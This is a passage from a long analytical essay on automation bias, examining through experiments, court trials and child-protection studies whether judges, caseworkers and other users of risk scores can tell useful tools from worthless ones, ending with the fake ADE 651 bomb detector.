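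The forcing functions made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that they therefore brought no significant net benefit, while Ventura and colleagues write that they can improve the joint performance of person and machine. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff who were given the choice would probably stop using the forcing functions.

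A forced check can reduce accuracy slightly if the tool is good and improve it by more if the tool is worthless. Suppose the check lowers acceptance of right advice from 80% to 70% and of wrong advice from 60% to 45%. In 100 disagreements with a validated tool that is right in 70 of them, users lose 7 right answers and avoid 4.5 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.5 right answers. If the tool is instead a placebo, and users are right in 71 of the 100 disagreements and the tool in 29, they lose about 3 right answers and avoid about 11 wrong ones, a net gain of about 8.

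Buçinca, Lin and colleagues cite further support from Green and Chen, who compared several ways of presenting advice and found that people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. But deciding first is weak protection on its own, since the people who deferred to a random robot had already given their own answers. Writing down the first answer also leaves a record of agreements and reversals that an organisation can later compare with outcomes.

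### Withholding some of the advice

A tool can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 cases, but on only 10 of the 20 that are hardest for it. If it gives no advice on those 20, it is right on 70 of the other 80, or 87.5%. A placebo can't improve this way, because its answers are equally random in every case.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react when an AI withholds advice. They analysed 455 people's answers to eight questions about personal finance. Each question had two good options and two or three bad ones, and participants chose before they saw the AI's recommendation. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and then saw "No advice available" on two questions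 that the researchers had picked at random. The researchers compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two questions, where both groups received it.

| Participants | Always received advice | Sometimes received none |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between self-rated experts and less confident participants, although the drop among the less confident was not itself significant. Among self-rated experts who had begun with a bad option, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session for those who always received advice, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, for those who sometimes received none. Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of weighing one recommendation after another. Those who sometimes received none did report less mental effort, but the researchers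 estimate that the lower effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

All the advice in this experiment was right, so accepting more of it could only help. We don't know whether self-rated experts would also have accepted more wrong advice. This is a concern because the AI's random silences made them more receptive despite carrying no information about when it was reliable. A placebo that occasionally declined to answer might also make experts more receptive by appearing selective.

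### Awareness of automation bias

European law relies partly on users' vigilance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In the United States, Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar approach when it ordered that judges be told about the limitations of risk scores such as COMPAS.

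None of the experiments described so far shows that awareness alone helps. Participants in the drone simulation and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues received a warning that the machine could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating a model's output, yet wrong advice still misled many of them. We can't tell whether the warning or training helped, because none of these experiments had a comparison group without it. The warning display did raise doctors' scores, but an on-screen prompt during a case does more than make someone aware of a general tendency.

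There is also reason to expect little from awareness, because a caseworker who knows that people tend to over-rely on software still doesn't know whether her own tool is a placebo or which of its answers are wrong. She can trust every score a little less, which would help her if the tool is worthless but hurt her if it is good.

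## Judges and risk scores: trials, court records and interviews

Because of *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin requires any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to include a written warning about their limitations. COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates how likely people are to reoffend. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after the police linked him to a drive-by shooting. His judge read a report with COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, and mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the tool's maker kept its formula secret and he couldn't challenge the result. The state's Supreme Court rejected the appeal. It ruled that judges may read COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

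### What a judge can do with a warning

The warning covers five points:

- The maker treats the formula as a trade secret, so the court can't see how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
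- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin.
- The developers designed it to help corrections officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges set sentences.

Only the fourth point directly concerns whether the scores predict anything about Wisconsin defendants. A secret formula makes a score harder to challenge, but researchers can still validate it using only the scores and the defendants' later criminal records. The point about groups applies to every statistical prediction, good or bad.

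A judge who takes the warning seriously can ask for a local validation study or give every COMPAS score less weight. Giving every score less weight helps only if the scores are poor, and the same is true of a general awareness of automation bias. The warning is the same for every defendant and would not change if a fault turned the scores into random numbers. A more useful note would give the reconviction rate among Wisconsin defendants with the same score next to the rate for all defendants, so the judge could see how far the two differ.

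### Random labels and invented defendants

None of the studies of judges described here gave the same people both a valid score and an uninformative one. The closest is *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 309 people who worked in American juvenile courts. Only 15% were judges or magistrates, and 79% were probation officers. Everyone read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied whether he was described as Black or White and whether his risk level was low, moderate, high or very high. They kept everything else the same, so the risk label was a placebo that had nothing to do with the boy.

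Participants randomly shown a higher risk label thought the boy was more likely to reoffend, and those who thought so were more likely to order or recommend that he live away from home. But the label had no significant overall effect on these orders or recommendations.

Participants had no reason to suspect the label and saw only one case, so it would be harsh to call them gullible. The result may exaggerate how much attention court staff pay to labels, because McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people who failed a question about the boy's age, race, gender or risk level. Wrong answers about risk were most common among those who had read "very high", perhaps because that label seemed so odd for a first arrest. Excluding people who had not taken in the label leaves a sample in which it has more influence.

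One experiment, in which all the participants were judges, varied whether they saw risk information but not how good it was. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), 340 judges each read one of four versions of a case, in which the defendant was either relatively affluent or relatively poor and the file either included a risk assessment or did not. They then chose probation, jail or prison. The same assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The proposed explanation is that judges ordinarily treat poverty as a reason for leniency, but treat it as a sign of danger when prompted to think about risk.

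This matters for measuring reliance because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk information lowers the share of affluent defendants sent to jail or prison from 50% to 40% and raises the share of poor defendants from 40% to 50%. The overall share stays at 45%, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that judges had ignored the information.

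### A trial in a Wisconsin bail court

Something similar happened in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, believe it was the first to test how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real cases. At a first hearing in the county, a judge decides whether to release someone on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

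From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Researchers therefore know what the tool recommended even when the judge never saw it.

The first year produced 1,891 cases. The judge ordered a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and in 705 of the 948 with one, so the printout seems to have made almost no difference to the overall rate of signature bonds. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) also compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the judge demanded cash.

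| PSA recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |

With the printout, the judge set cash bail more often where the PSA recommended it and less often where it did not. Agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), from 70% to 75.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Disagreements fell by about a fifth. The printout also listed the defendant's criminal history, so the judge may have been responding partly to those facts rather than to the scores.

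The column without the printout shows the problem with raw agreement. The judge saw no recommendations in these cases, yet demanded cash from 43% of the people for whom the PSA recommended it and 15% of the others. That 28-point gap exists because the judge and the tool respond to similar facts. Court records showing harsher decisions for people with higher scores are therefore weak evidence that judges use the scores.

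Agreeing more with the PSA did not make the judge measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Their method, described earlier, can estimate the change in errors despite the selective labels. They found no significant change for any of the three outcomes. They also looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash and where it did not, and found no sign that the judge overrode it in the right cases.

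We can't conclude from this that the PSA is a placebo. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, but that result depends on the recommendation, which can be poor even when the score behind it is sensible. The PSA recommended cash in 36% of cases, and the judge demanded it in 25%. Only about 6% of defendants went on to commit a violent crime. If about 6% would have done so on a signature bond, a tool that recommended cash for 36% would do so unnecessarily in at least 30% of all cases, judged by violent crime alone, even if it ranked everyone perfectly. The problem could be the formula's threshold for recommending cash. Imai and colleagues also conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county puts a very high priority on preventing missed court dates and new crimes.

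The trial compared a score with no score, so it can't show whether the judge's agreement with the recommendations would have risen as much if they had been random. A third group of cases with shuffled scores would have tested this, but a court could hardly defend giving a judge meaningless numbers about real people. In a close case, a random recommendation might settle the matter as easily as a real one. At one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

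These figures come from the first year of randomisation, so the estimates in the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), take precedence. The county ended randomisation before that report was published. A December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that from January 2020 clerks would print the PSA for eligible defendants in custody, without the random split.

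### Two decades of scores in Virginia

Virginia has a much longer record. In the early 2000s its courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, such as theft and drug offences, and recommending an alternative to the usual jail or prison term for those who scored below a cutoff. They also began scoring sex offenders, and the state's guidelines allow longer sentences for those with high scores. Judges may disregard either score.

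Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores were just above or below a cutoff. These people are nearly identical, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff should come from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above the cutoff for their group were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

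In these jumps, a one-point difference in score changed sentences by roughly a quarter or a third, even though it barely changes the estimate of someone's risk. Judges were relying on the recommendation attached to the score, perhaps partly because it belongs to official guidelines. They did not follow it blindly, since fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced. Among nonviolent offenders, jail and prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, and the total stayed the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the riskier people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret as a sign that judges did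 not find them useful.

One reason for the disappointing result is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. After Virginia introduced the scores, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac also found that prison made high-risk people less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing, so later reoffending did not cancel out the benefit of locking them up.

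The score may also be weak. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending (an R² below 0.03). A score this weak is not necessarily a placebo. Suppose a score divides defendants into two equal groups, and 14% of one group and 26% of the other reoffend. The R² is only 0.0225 and the AUC 0.59, although one group reoffends at almost twice the rate of the other. By the test used for the earlier tallies, a judge would need to know the outcomes of about 270 defendants to distinguish this score from noise.

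Virginia's sentencing commission had found a much stronger signal in a 2012 check on drug offenders. Within three years of release, 12% of those it rated lower-risk had a new felony conviction, compared with 44% of those it rated higher-risk. A judge could recognise a gap that wide from about 47 cases, split evenly between the two groups. But she would have to wait years for the outcomes, and she might hear of a new conviction only if the person returned to her court.

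Judges in Virginia differ widely in how they use the scores. In the year to mid-2016, 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence, compared with 23% of higher-risk ones. For individual judges, the low-risk figure ranged from 7% to 85%. In a postal survey that ended in January 2018, 85 of the state's 161 circuit judges responded. Eight in ten thought that sentences for drug and property offenders should take account of the risk of reoffending, but only about half said that they always or almost always considered the score. At least one judge doubted the predictions themselves and likened the worksheets to consulting a psychic. Seven in ten described the local alternatives to prison, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, which would limit the use of even a perfect score.

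In Texas, reliance faded much faster. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, which abruptly introduced risk scores for bail decisions. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted longer than two months. Judges are unlikely to have discovered in that time that the scores were poor, because many defendants would not yet have had the chance to miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judges probably returned to old habits rather than responding to anything they had learned about the tool.

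### Judges who called their tool useless

Records show what judges did with a score but not why. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's criminal justice system, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool the state had introduced in July 2020. Five of the judges called it useless or worthless. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did. The state's own analysis also found the tool had made no difference.

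Their complaint makes sense given what appeared on the form. The tool adds up points for such things as age and earlier convictions and sorts people into low, typical and high risk, but after years of public protest the state had removed the score from the form. Judges instead saw "Additional Information" if the person was at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report, and a judge could not tell from it whether the person was at low or high risk. Judges therefore received very little of the score's information, however well it predicted reconviction.

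Judges gave several reasons for ignoring the tool:

- They already had settled habits about when to order a background report, and nearly half did not find the reports helpful. In many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.
- Many knew little about the tool. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe that it was in use in their county.
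- About half worried that a formula would overlook the defendant's humanity.
- Some feared racial bias, or thought that an experienced judge would do better.
- A background report can take 60 days or more, which a low-risk defendant might have to spend in jail.

A few objections concerned predictive validity. One judge cited an outside audit that found the high-risk category less accurate than the low-risk one, and another wanted to see the mathematics behind the tool. But Pruss reports that doubts about the predictions were usually secondary and tended to come up later, when she asked about other concerns. Several critics of the tool were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. None of the reasons she describes came from a judge comparing the tool's output with what defendants later did.

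Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and she suspects those who did knew more about the tool than most judges. Their accounts of their own motives may also be incomplete. Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them.

### What it means when a judge ignores a score

Some researchers would see this as a harmful mistake. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm that decided whom to detain before trial reduced crime by up to 24% without increasing the number of people in jail. If judges predict as badly as this implies, those who ignore a good score harm the public because they can't see its value. The theory explains how that could happen, since a judge would need hundreds of cases with known outcomes to recognise a weak but useful score.

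But a judge may also be right that a score adds little. A tool built from age and criminal record may overlap heavily with what she already knows, and even a score with a respectable AUC can be of no use to someone who has already taken the same facts into account. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it brought no measurable gain in accuracy. This doesn't prove that she judged the score's value correctly, because she might have treated a much better score the same way.

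A third possibility is that judges believe the score but set it aside for other reasons. Sentencing is also about blame, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for milder punishment. This could explain why Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations for young people. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have mistaken such choices for errors of prediction. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a judge who doubted that age predicts crime would behave in the same way. Two of the judges in Pennsylvania objected to the use of age, pointing out that the police tend to stop members of minorities at a younger age. Bail hearings should be a cleaner test than sentencing, because bail law is mainly about what the defendant will do next.

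Following a score is also ambiguous evidence that a judge trusts it. In Virginia, the scores for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet these offenders received shorter sentences on average after the scores were introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges politically, because a judge who had been lenient could cite the score if the person reoffended. A placebo would offer the same protection as long as nobody knew it was a placebo.

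An experiment could separate these explanations by asking judges for their own estimate of the risk before and after they see the score, as well as for a decision. Suppose a judge puts the risk at 20% and a validated score puts it at 40%. If her estimate stays at 20%, she does not believe the score. If it rises to 40% but her decision stays the same, she probably has other aims. If her first estimate had been 38%, the score would have added little to what she already believed. McPhee and colleagues asked for both an estimate and a decision, but only after participants had read the label.

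## Child-protection workers and risk scores: trials, a software fault and recorded meetings

Researchers have been able to observe people using risk scores more closely in child protection than in most other professions. Judges seldom have to say what they think of a score, but child-protection workers in Colorado read scores in teams and discuss them aloud, and researchers have transcribed some of these discussions. Other researchers have studied a county whose software sometimes displayed the wrong score, and have linked another county's decisions to hospital records.

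### What the workers decide and what the score predicts

A teacher, doctor, police officer or relative calls a hotline to report possible abuse or neglect. Workers then decide, often within minutes, whether the agency should investigate. If they decide against it, the family may never learn that anyone called.

The workers described here could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated risk from a family's past records. In Colorado, it ranks children by the chance that the authorities will remove them from home within two years. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report that in the county they studied this chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model had an AUC of 0.76. Among children whose scores the workers could not see, those with higher scores also had more later hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. This is stronger evidence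 of validity than removals alone, because the agency doesn't control hospital visits but plays a large part in deciding on removals.

The model leaves out the allegation. A child with no history will probably get a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child may get a 20 because of a long family history, even if the call describes nothing that legally counts as maltreatment. Workers who always followed the score would therefore make serious mistakes, and workers who often depart from it may still think it is accurate.

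### The fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. The tool scored each child in a report on the risk of removal from home and the risk of another call to the hotline, and workers saw the highest score. If any child's removal score reached 18, the screen marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

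Some of the scores were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All reports marked mandatory | 66% |
| Reports marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
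| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Workers were less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was wrong, and they investigated many families whose scores were too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still open the county's records. The fault had changed the model's inputs but not the files, so a worker might see several earlier reports beside a surprisingly low score. The workers had also learned to read these files before the tool arrived, and new staff might not do as well. In experiments, clinicians who followed wrong advice usually had no access to correct data that the tool lacked.

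The table shows that workers did not follow the tool blindly, but they could have produced the same pattern without noticing any errors. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58% of the reports that a correct calculation would have marked as mandatory, compared with about 45% of all reports. Even workers who never saw the tool's output would therefore investigate more of the correctly marked reports than of the wrongly marked ones.

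The recalculated scores may also exaggerate the workers' skill. Some differed from the displayed scores because the records had changed since the call, for instance when the agency identified a different person as the suspected abuser. If an investigation led to such a change and the change raised the family's score, it would look as if the workers had already spotted the higher risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

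Once they had the tool, workers investigated 71% of the reports that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%. They investigated reports that had wrongly lost the label about as often as the rest, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is puzzling, because if the label caused the increase, workers should have investigated those reports less often. There may have been too few of them to show a drop, or the tool may have prompted workers to read every file more carefully.

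At most, the workers caught individual errors in a working tool. Most displayed scores were the same as the correct ones or very close, so they were still quite informative. The workers do not seem to have discovered the fault, though De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the screen had listed the data behind each score.

Reading the files could not show whether the tool was predicting the right thing. The first version predicted further calls as well as removal. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score for further calls could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, so a worker who disregarded a correctly calculated score of 19 might have been right about the child. The county introduced an improved model in December 2018, according to the department's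 *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Later versions predict only removal.

### Fewer injuries without more investigations of high scorers

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about six workers heard the details of new reports. For a random half of households, someone read out the children's scores before the team discussed what to do. For the others, the software showed no score. The teams did not have to use the tool, but their notes included a score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

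Children in the group with scores later had an average of 0.15 hospital admissions for injury, 29% fewer than the 0.21 in the other group. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The estimate comes from the 3,431 children who entered in the first year of the trial. Grimon and Mills had not planned this restriction in advance, but they report that the main hospital results also hold in the full sample. Admissions for cancer and COVID, which maltreatment should not affect, did not change. One of the tool's developers led the research programme that supported the trial.

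Workers investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and the share hardly differed at any score level, so more investigations of high-scoring families do not explain the result. An earlier draft reported that teams with the tool shifted investigations from high-scoring families to low-scoring ones, but Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn that finding. The evidence for it was weak (p = 0.098) and depended on 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings where, according to the notes, nobody opened the tool.

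When the teams saw scores, they chose different families to investigate among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, up from 6%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm, though this difference was only marginally significant. The agency had not intervened with those families at that point, so the improvement suggests that the teams had chosen better. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the teams lost less to poor discrimination while relying on the tool no more than before.

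The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with a score were about 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059, just short of statistical significance) and 6.5% more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Nearly all the health benefit came from reports where the notes recorded some uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

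### Whether the benefit required workers to recognise quality

A team can benefit in this way without knowing or asking how accurate the score is. Suppose a score of 17 prompts someone to check which of three siblings lives with the stepfather named in the call. The answer may improve the decision, but a random score of 17 would have prompted the same check.

Grimon and Mills acknowledge they cannot rule this out, because just seeing a number may have reminded workers to consider the family's history. They think the scores themselves mattered, partly because the effects differed by score. For example, teams talked more about timing only when children scored in the top three fifths of the scale. But these children also have a longer history to discuss, so a general reminder to look at history could produce the same pattern.

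Their other evidence is that, without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. With the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. A random number seems less likely to have had this effect, although a reminder to read the file might also have done so by showing teams that it contained little of concern. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the estimate is imprecise.

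Only a third group with shuffled scores could have separated the two explanations, and such a group would be as hard to justify here as in the Dane County bail court. If a valid score leads workers to review the files that most need another look, it should prevent more injuries than a random score.

The trial therefore shows that a validated score can help people who do not follow it closely and may have no idea how accurate it is. Their freedom to depart from it probably mattered too. Using assumptions that favoured the algorithm, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. When they assumed a realistic benefit from investigating, that rule did no better than the teams with the tool, though the difference was too uncertain to establish which was better.

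### What teams said when they saw the score

Douglas County, also in Colorado, randomly assigned teams to see a similar score and let researchers film the teams' meetings soon after it introduced the tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some with a score and some without. The teams had instructions to open the score only after discussing a report and forming a first view.

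When the score matched the team's view, workers expressed satisfaction and moved on. No one in the transcripts questioned a score that agreed with the team.

Workers disregarded scores in the middle of the scale. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. This is partly reasonable, since a score that indicates average risk gives little reason to revise a judgement in either direction. But a 10, in the middle of the scale, probably meant below-average risk. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal and those with a 20 had a 35% chance, so a few very high scores raise the average. The screen displayed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the score.

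Workers paid most attention to a score when it conflicted with their own judgment, and usually looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to old events, that the score probably reflected a parent's drinking, or that the tool had no information about the services a family was already receiving. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.

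Many of these objections were fair, since the tool did ignore the current allegation. Others were guesses. Workers sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the model did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the material or did not understand the scores. Nobody seems to have opposed the tool on principle, whereas some of the judges who disregarded their scores did.

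Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a worker to alert colleagues already dealing with the same child, so that they could add a new allegation of sexual abuse to their investigation.

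Across the reports, scores were not significantly associated with decisions, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate association. By a rough calculation from the published estimate, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from 60% lower to nearly twice as high when the score was ten points higher.

### Larger evaluations and why they differ

The recordings were part of a larger trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. Eiermann and colleagues describe the tool's effect as unexpectedly modest. Workers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no more willing to dismiss low-risk ones, perhaps because they feared missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit.

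The largest study comes from an unnamed county in the western United States that launched a similar tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared the two sets of meetings using about 130,000 records. They conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive type of investigation more often, but had no effect on high-risk reports.

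This study deserves less weight than its size suggests. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were about the same. Haim and Vaithianathan could not check whether that gap existed before the launch because the timestamps were unreliable. The paper's results also conflict, with use of the tool linked to fewer repeat reports in one table and more in another. A third table suggests that teams with access to the tool investigated more high-risk reports, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Vaithianathan also led the development of such tools.

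Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects faded even though teams opened the score more and more often. Workers may have stopped taking the score seriously. They may also have learned from it which families to worry about and used that knowledge in the afternoon too, which would shrink the difference between the sessions. The records can't show which explanation is right.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a much more direct response in a new trial in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score ordered more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though some of that drop could be automatic, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the calls.

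| Place | How staff received the score | Response to high scores | Later outcomes for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | While screening, with a supervisor's approval needed to override some scores | More investigations | Not measured |
| Colorado county studied by Grimon and Mills | Before the team's discussion | No change in the number of investigations | 29% fewer injury admissions |
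| Douglas County | After the team's first discussion | Slightly more investigations | Not described by Eiermann and colleagues |
| Western county | In morning meetings only | No change, according to the paper's conclusion | Conflicting results |
| Northampton County | With the case records, when choosing which cases needed closer scrutiny | More services and placements | Fewer later reports |

The timing of the score may explain much of the contrast between the two Colorado counties with trials. A score that arrives before the discussion can influence what the team looks up. In Douglas County, the score arrived after the team had formed a view, and workers mostly took it as confirmation or explained it away. Making people decide first may therefore keep them from learning much from a good tool. No trial has compared the two orders directly, and the counties differ in other ways.

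Rules also affect compliance, as they did for judges in Virginia. In Allegheny County, workers who wanted to override a mandatory label had to persuade a supervisor, and they investigated more of the high-risk reports. Having to persuade a supervisor gives workers a reason to comply whether or not they believe the score.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. The transcripts show whether a team reversed its decision after seeing a score. The tool in the trial by Grimon and Mills might also have looked like a failure by that standard, since teams investigated no more high-scoring families than before. Its benefit appeared only in hospital records. We therefore can't conclude from two changed decisions that the Douglas County score was useless, or from the 29% reduction that workers elsewhere would benefit as much.

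### Whether a team would notice a random score

The habits recorded in Douglas County would make a placebo harder to detect. Suppose a broken program produces every score from 1 to 20 equally often, and a team ignores scores from 7 to 14, which make up 40% of the total. Another 30% will support the team's decision by chance, whatever it is. The remaining 30% will contradict the decision, but the team can dismiss each of these by saying that the tool puts too much weight on history or lacks context.

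Counting how often the tool's scores match its own decisions might not help a team either. If scores and decisions really had no association in Douglas County, the working tool's scores matched the teams' decisions no more often than random scores would have.

The workers had a better test, although they treated it as a game. Before opening the score, they sometimes tried to guess it, and they expected a high number for any family with a long history. One said the tool would have a problem if a child's death in the family did not produce a high score. A program that gave random scores would soon fail this test, because half of its scores would be 10 or lower. After four families with very long histories, there is a 94% chance that at least one would have received such a score.

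But the guessing game tests only whether the score follows a family's history. A tool that added up old reports would pass, even in a county where old reports did not predict which children would come to harm. To discover that failure, workers would need to know what later happened to the children they decided not to investigate, and they hear about those children only if someone calls again. Grimon and Mills could find out because a state hospital association agreed to link its records to the agency's.

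## Case reports: how weak or worthless tools were found out

In Colorado, researchers could judge a risk score because they had hospital records that the workers never saw. Most tools in everyday use don't get this kind of check. When a tool turned out to be weak or worthless, we can ask whether its users noticed or someone else had to test it to find out.

### Bomb detectors that detected nothing

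The clearest real-world example of a placebo tool is the ADE 651, a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed that it could detect explosives and drugs at a distance if the user inserted the right card. The judge who sentenced him described sales of more than 7,000 devices to the Iraqi government and other buyers, at $2,500 to $30,000 each (Hone, 2013, *R -v- James McCormick*). Each device cost less than $50 to make. Belgium, Niger and Saudi Arabia were also customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (2013). Another British seller, Gary Bolton, charged up to £22,000 for a similar device, the GT200, which he sold in Thailand, Kenya and Mexico.

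Hone said that soldiers, police, customs officers and hotel security staff had trusted their lives to McCormick's devices. He attributed their belief to McCormick's salesmanship and the false claims in his promotional material. The design probably helped too, because a loose antenna swings when the hand tilts slightly. A guard who suspects a driver can make it point at the car without meaning to, and the device then seems to confirm his suspicion, like the tool that flags tattoos.

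Bombs are so rare that a worthless bomb detector whose antenna swung at random towards 1% of cars would classify about 99% of cars correctly. When guards search the cars it picks out and find nothing, they can assume that those cars had carried explosives earlier.

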